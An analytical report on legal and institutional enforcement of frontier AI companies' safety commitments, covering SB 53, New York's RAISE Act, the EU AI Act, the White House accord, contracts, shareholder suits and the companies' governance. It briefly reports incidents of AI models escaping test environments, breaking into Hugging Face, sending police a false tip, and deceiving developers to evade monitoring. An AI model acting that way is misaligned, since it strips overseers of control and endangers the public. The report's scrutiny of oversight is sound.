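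California sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly over the Hugging Face break-in, about six weeks after serving a subpoena. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth first. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its controls and test environments.

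All of these cases are at an early stage, and the claims are still allegations. One useful difference from the FTC's inquiry is that a court will eventually have to decide whether a developer's public statements about safety were true.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can be enforced without proof that a consumer was misled. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

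California law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it runs in-house. With few exceptions, the developer decides what the framework says about these subjects, but failing to follow the published framework violates state law.

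Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition excludes the harm that the eight states describe, which happens to one user at a time.

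California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Amendments to the bill removed an earlier requirement to disclose internal assessments publicly, according to a California Legislature analysis.

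SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban covers statements outside the official framework, so lying in Anthropic's separate RSP or in a Risk Report would violate SB 53, even though breaking a promise in the RSP may not.

The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. When Anthropic gave assurances about its safeguards in February 2026, it apparently did not know that its biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms, which suggests good faith. It is much more doubtful that it was reasonable to give assurances about the classifiers without checking that they were running everywhere. A court would first have to decide, however, that the statements were materially misleading.

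Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition leaves out many incidents that worry people. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police clearly falls outside the definition, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere may well too.

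A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. The original bill set the limit at $10 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every 16 minutes. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no penalty under this provision, even if it makes false statements. Safe Superintelligence could therefore train an enormous model before it has any customers and still be exempt from the penalty.

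Only the attorney general may sue for these penalties. A rival, customer or campaign group that spots a broken promise can complain, but the state decides whether to sue.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, made such a complaint in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Midas read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving staff or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

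OpenAI replied that its wording had been ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model was both strong at hacking and able to work alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. California is not known to have taken any action on the complaint.

Both readings may have been honest, but OpenAI wrote the sentence and could have corrected it before the release. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often choose the reading that is worse for the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, although it requires courts to interpret the statute itself liberally. Without such a rule, a developer can gain from writing its framework unclearly.

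Midas complained again in September, alleging that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is easier to check because anyone can see whether OpenAI published the assessments. It would be a good first case under SB 53 because a court could decide it without judging how dangerous the models are.

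### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, so the two laws now overlap heavily. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. This specialised office could detect when a developer violates its safety framework without relying on Midas to report it.

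Federal law does not yet override either statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of those laws as already overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that the president and the FTC have no power to override state laws on their own.

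Congress can override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover these subjects. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has been reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump could veto the bill.

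Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes an industry representative who warned that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. This concern applies more to chatbot rules than to SB 53, which mainly burdens companies with at least half a billion dollars in revenue. A Utah legislator on the same panel objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". A strong federal minimum that let states add to it would address most of his concern, but it would not give companies the single rule they want.

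### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they have promised anything. Everyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

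These duties are broad, so in July 2025 the EU published a more specific Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the code is a voluntary way to show compliance and does not replace the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. In the safety chapter, signatories agree to write a framework, much as in California, and to report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

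The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's 2026 sales were twice its first-half figure, the maximum fine would be almost $1 billion.

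The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set concerned safety and security, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate training-data summaries. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside testing and the monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

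On 6 November the office asked both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told reporters the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the answers.

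The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins began in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

That position would produce an odd rule, under which a developer has no duty to contain a test until the containment has failed. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55 of the Act. As KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes, Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them. The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption covers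 only work done before a model goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic might well win if the model was not yet on sale.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September the president and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that each company should have: controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

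These measures are sensible, and a developer that followed them might have found out sooner that its classifiers were off. But the accord has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* adds that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing".

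The voluntary accord has some advantages. It took effect at once and included xAI and Meta, which have said less about safety than Anthropic has. The four steps can also still be made law later. The European Union already requires outside testing of the most capable models by law, according to Virkkunen.

The accord may be more enforceable than it was meant to be. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text at length, including the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and a reference to building trust with customers. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor was checking its controls but had never hired one, the FTC could treat that as an ordinary deceptive claim. That theory would not cover a company that hired a poor auditor and described the arrangement accurately.

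### Do enforceable promises become weaker ones?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer whose framework says it will "consider" outside testing faces less legal risk than one whose framework guarantees it. The law requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, but a developer might comply by addressing them all in cautious language that commits it to very little.

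Some of Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction. Its separate compliance framework lets it keep ambitious promises outside that framework, where breaking them is not automatically illegal. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but this is weaker evidence because the law was probably not the main reason. Karnofsky had begun pressing for a new policy seven months before California enacted SB 53, and the reasons Anthropic gave would have applied without the law.

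The strength of the incentive depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will want to break a particular promise, and breaking it would always bring a fine. If the fine were $1 million, the promise would have an expected cost of $200,000, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. If the fine were $1 billion, the expected cost would be $200 million, and the company's lawyers would surely remove the promise. SB 53's low cap on penalties therefore does little to discourage strong promises, but also little to make companies keep them. The risk of lawsuits and bad publicity further discourages companies from making strong promises and gives them more reason to keep those they make.

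Raising only the cap on fines would be a mistake, because developers could limit their exposure by promising less in their frameworks. The EU can threaten much larger fines with less risk of this because a developer cannot escape the duty to reduce systemic risk by writing a modest framework. The developer can argue that modest measures are enough, but the Commission can disagree. California legislators could do something similar by setting minimum requirements, such as a yearly outside test of every safeguard the framework relies on, and attaching the heavier penalties to those.

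A developer should also be able to promise more than the minimum without taking on the same legal risk. The law could let a company withdraw one of these additional promises if it announced the change in advance, but penalize it for breaking a promise it was still advertising. The public would have less certainty that these promises would last, but companies would have less reason to avoid putting them in writing.

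Developers can be careful even when the law is weak. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that they cited their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. No law seems to have forced those decisions. The companies' call for regulation is also consistent with self-interest, since a common minimum standard would stop less careful competitors from gaining on them while they pause.

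Governments will need to revise any minimum as models change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The law doesn't assign any agency to compare each year's frameworks with the previous year's and report whether companies have weakened their promises.

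## How can customers, investors, staff and the public enforce safety commitments?

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so customers, investors and employees have to use other rights, such as those that come from a contract or a block of shares. Members of the public without such rights can only complain, though companies have sometimes given in to complaints within days.

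### What the customer's contract covers

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard agreement for businesses, Anthropic may not train models on a customer's content and must keep it confidential. It must also give 30 days' notice before it ends the agreement without a reason or changes the terms, unless the law requires it to act sooner. A customer who caught Anthropic training on its documents could ask a court to order the company to stop.

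Anthropic promises much less about the service itself. It supplies its models "as is" and does not guarantee accurate answers or uninterrupted service. It can suspend a customer immediately for several reasons, including if serving that customer would materially raise its costs, and need only make reasonable efforts to give notice. Windsurf said it had less than a week's warning in 2025. Under these terms, Windsurf might have had little ground for complaint despite the 30-day rule.

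The limits on compensation are stricter still. For most claims, neither side can recover lost profits or the cost of a replacement, and neither owes more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a start-up pays Anthropic $40,000 a year and loses $500,000 in sales because the model suddenly gets worse, it could recover at most $40,000, and probably less, because the lost sales don't count. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, individual subscribers can recover at most 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is larger.

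California law, which governs most of the business contracts, does not let a company cap its liability for fraud or deliberate injury. If a customer could prove that Anthropic had secretly weakened its model's answers and misled the customer about this, the cap might not apply. But the customer would normally have to spend 45 days trying to settle, then bring an individual case before a single arbitrator, because the terms rule out class actions. Few customers would go to that trouble over a few hundred dollars' worth of bad answers, even if thousands had lost the same amount.

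A safety framework is not normally part of the contract. Anthropic's terms list the documents that make up the whole agreement, such as its usage policy and price list, and the RSP is not among them. Each side does warrant that performing the agreement won't violate its "corporate rules", but that phrase more naturally means a company's charter and bylaws than a policy like the RSP. If the wording is unclear, the customer can't ask a court to read it against Anthropic as the drafter, as courts often do, because both sides agree to treat neither of them as the drafter.

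A large customer can negotiate for more than the standard terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises companies that buy AI to ask for notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have the problem fixed and, where possible, a way to leave the contract. A bank that spends millions on Claude might get these terms, but a start-up that pays by credit card has to accept the standard ones.

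People with no contract could try promissory estoppel, a rule that sometimes lets a court enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. An engineer who gave up another job because of Anthropic's promise to pause could point to a real loss, but would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a policy that Anthropic had reserved the right to change.

### What shareholders can claim

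Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave investors a new way to seek damages for false statements about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents, even if the company believed it. For later statements, shareholders mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which forbids fraud in buying or selling securities. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A system card or Risk Report can be the basis for such a claim if investors would take it seriously.

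Investors, like consumers, generally can't win a lawsuit over a company's vague boasts. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in 2009 that every federal appeals court to consider the question had rejected claims based on "statements of corporate optimism". Courts do allow claims over statements about particular facts. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022) describes a suit against the coal company Peabody, in which the judge let investors sue over what it had said about a fire in one of its mines but dismissed their claims about its other statements.

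Shareholders sued another coal company, Massey Energy, over its claims about safety. After a fire killed two of its miners in 2006, Massey told investors that its formula for success was "safety first, production second and measurement third". In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Judge Irene Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia let the shareholders' case, *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), go ahead. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that she found they had alleged enough specific facts to support their claim that misleading statements about safety had caused their losses. A court approved a $265 million settlement in June 2014, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents shareholders.

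Massey's slogan alone would probably have counted as puffery, but the shareholders also alleged that Massey had misled them about its record of complying with safety rules. A developer risks the same allegation if its internal records contradict what it publishes. But the settlement went to investors for the fall in the value of their shares, not to the miners' families.

Anthropic's warnings to investors reduce its legal exposure, because an investor who received them can hardly claim that the company promised a safe product. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. It also warned that someone might inadvertently disable a safeguard.

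But a warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had warned of possible security problems without revealing one it had already found. Anthropic had already had such a failure with the classifiers on its contractors' platforms, but it disclosed this before the offering, so a claim on that point would be hard to win. Securities law therefore gives a listed developer a reason to disclose its failures, which partly offsets its reluctance to attract bad publicity.

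US law gives companies more protection when they make promises about the future than when they report facts. Listed companies are shielded from shareholder suits over forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering. If Anthropic now promised a safeguard for next year's models and attached suitable warnings, shareholders would struggle to sue over a failure to deliver it.

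Investors who sue would also need to show a loss. Fortune reported in December that Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their $83 offer price on the 4th, so anyone who had bought at that price and kept the shares had nothing to recover. And securities law gives nobody a claim if a developer endangers the public without deceiving its investors.

### Suing over the public benefit

Shareholders have another possible claim because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that Delaware law lets shareholders sue the board for neglecting the company's stated benefit if together they hold 2% of its stock or $2 million worth. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could therefore bring a case. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

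The $2 million alternative applies only to listed companies. Until OpenAI lists its shares, its investors need the full 2%, which would be worth $20 billion at the $1 trillion valuation mentioned in the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. But under the statute they meet this duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that nobody of sound judgement would approve.

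A Delaware court applied this test in July 2026, in a case described in the National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was about to break the terms of its debt. It accepted $20 million from two lenders and in return let them convert about $109 million of debt into shares at roughly $2.25 each, compared with a valuation of $15.50 a share in 2021. Conversion would have given the lenders about 85% of the company. Minority shareholders sued because the directors had not sought the best price. The court dismissed their claim because they had not plausibly alleged that the board committee that approved the deal was uninformed, conflicted or wasteful.

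That decision helps a board that wants to put safety before profit. But the same protection would presumably cover a board that studied the dangers of a model, took advice and released it anyway. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict under the statute, however large the holding. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, a figure that includes some options and would be worth up to about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave him around $4 billion.

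OpenAI's charter gives a plaintiff a clearer rule to cite than Anthropic's does. According to CNA, OpenAI's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. A director who delayed a safeguard to protect revenue would therefore be breaking the rule, whereas at Anthropic revenue is one of the things directors must weigh.

The public has no claim of its own in either company. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the stated benefit. Each company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law does not require an independent audit of the report.

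### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act without going to court, but they have less power than the phrase "a majority of the board" suggests. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, they fill three of the seven board seats by themselves. Shareholders elect another three directors, and the founders have 50.1% of the vote in those elections. The trustees nominate the seventh director but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee. Nasdaq usually requires this committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it.

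Anthropic's trustees can block a release they think is reckless by withholding approval if the Risk Report defends it mainly by arguing that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk from other developers. Otherwise, as Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The trustees cannot dismiss either of them, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees could replace their three directors with people who would vote for a delay, but those directors would still need a fourth vote.

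Outside shareholders can almost never step in if the trustees fail to act. Sharma writes that an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keeps at least that share until the lawsuit ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL gave before the listing, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion. The company, the trustees and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but an outsider would be most likely to accuse them of ignoring it.

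Most investors in a company this valuable want it to grow, and founder control lets the founders resist them when they press for a faster release. The founders' special share adjusts to keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the share begins to lapse once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row, and that Anthropic then has another 450 days before it buys the share back. Until then, Anthropic's structure protects its mission much better from investors than from the founders.

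### OpenAI's nonprofit and its regulators

OpenAI's directors once had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now, but they could not keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him in November 2023. They sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had no duty to make money for investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

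State attorneys general had more success because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it later agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) then announced that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, would not object to the revised plan, more than a year after she began her review.

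The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) lists the main conditions. The nonprofit appoints and removes the directors of the public benefit corporation. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews OpenAI's technology and can stop a release. Within a year, the nonprofit's board had to include at least two people who did not sit on the corporation's board, so that somebody could judge the business from outside. OpenAI signed a separate agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

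Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to when it dismissed Altman, but he returned in less than a week. The safety committee's power to stop a release is still more direct than any power Anthropic's trustees have in most cases. Its value depends on whether the committee would use it against a product customers were waiting for.

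Bonta and Jennings had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Anthropic was never a charity, so no state official can bargain with it over its mission in the same way.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding mission in court. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, alleging that they had betrayed its purpose to enrich themselves. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and he had three years to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez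 Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jurors answered only the first question on their form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Neither side can fairly cite the verdict as a judgement on OpenAI's conduct.

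A time limit on lawsuits makes a mission particularly hard to enforce, because companies usually drift from their missions gradually. A donor who sues over the first small change may look unreasonable, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue. But there is a good reason for the limit. By 2026, investors and employees had spent years building a business on the new structure, and undoing it would have harmed many people who had no part in the original promise. Someone who gives money for a stated purpose would do better to write down what counts as a breach and who may complain.

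### Speaking up and leaving

Employees are often the only people who can see that a company has broken a safety commitment. Anthropic gives its staff three ways to report concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also promises confidentiality. These channels may correct a mistake quickly, but the reports go to the company itself, and outsiders may never learn of the mistake.

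The law protects some employees better than others when they report concerns outside the company. SB 53 covers staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a breach of the statute, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other staff who reported the same things would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. Since Anthropic's listing, federal law also protects its staff if they report a fraud on shareholders. None of these laws clearly protects someone who tells a journalist that the company has dropped a promise it had no legal duty to keep.

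Contracts can also stop former staff from criticising a developer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI began releasing former staff from the promise. Jan Leike, who left that month, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike soon joined Anthropic.

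Two more people left in autumn 2026. One was the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, largely shared Coxon's concern. Speaking for himself, he put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he judged current models low-risk. At the end of the month, Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic had recently pledged to publish more about how it uses AI to build its next models, though it is unclear how much Coxon influenced the pledge.

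By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Robinson was unusually well placed to judge, but outsiders can't test a claim about culture as they can a claim that a particular report was false. His resignation is a good reason for a regulator to ask for documents, but weaker evidence of what they contain.

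In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to quit. A developer that loses these people loses their work and some of the trust it gains by employing them. But the staff most likely to follow his advice are also the most likely to notice a broken commitment and object to it. If the company replaced them with people who worried less, outsiders would know even less about what it was doing. A group that left together and named the changes that would bring it back would be harder to ignore than people leaving one at a time. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how strong a collective threat to quit can be, though they used it to restore their chief executive.

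### Grading the promises

Outside researchers have tried to measure whether companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight pledges that developers made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

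The scores are based on what companies had disclosed publicly, so a zero for security may mean that a company had poor security or that it did not describe its security measures. A company could also raise its score by writing a better web page. The method is suitable for checking promises to publish something, but much less reliable for checking promises to do something the public can't see.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks under the 2024 Seoul commitments with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The scores measure how good the promises are, not whether companies keep them, so a company that followed a modest framework exactly would still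 score badly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, covers both companies' promises and their conduct in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, partly by surveying the companies, and asked independent experts to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The Institute's views may have influenced what it chose to measure, but the experts still ranked the companies that talk most about safety above those that say less.

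All three gradings came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and a yearly score is too slow to catch a change like that. Journalists can be quicker. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* came out the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and reported that the company had reached ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4 as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its later revisions. Readers got an explanation within hours, but Anthropic did not restore the promise.

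### Fast pressure, narrow results

Criticism made Anthropic stop hiding its limit on Fable 5 within two days, but the limit itself stayed. Legal routes are far slower. Massey's shareholders waited more than four years after the explosion for their settlement, and Musk spent about two years on a case that ended over a missed deadline. Delaware's review of OpenAI took over a year, but it settled who controls the company.

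Much of the difference comes from how much a company would lose by giving in. Anthropic could show users a notice without losing much, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping an exit agreement that embarrassed it. But Anthropic might lose its place at the frontier if it renewed its promise to pause. Critics attacked the loss of that promise at least as seriously as the hidden limit, and Anthropic responded with clarifications. Customers and staff also have more influence than the general public, because a developer needs their money and work every week.

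People also can't protest about problems they don't know exist. Nobody could have campaigned about the disabled classifiers while even Anthropic didn't know about them, and SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who noticed, because it covers only certain employees.
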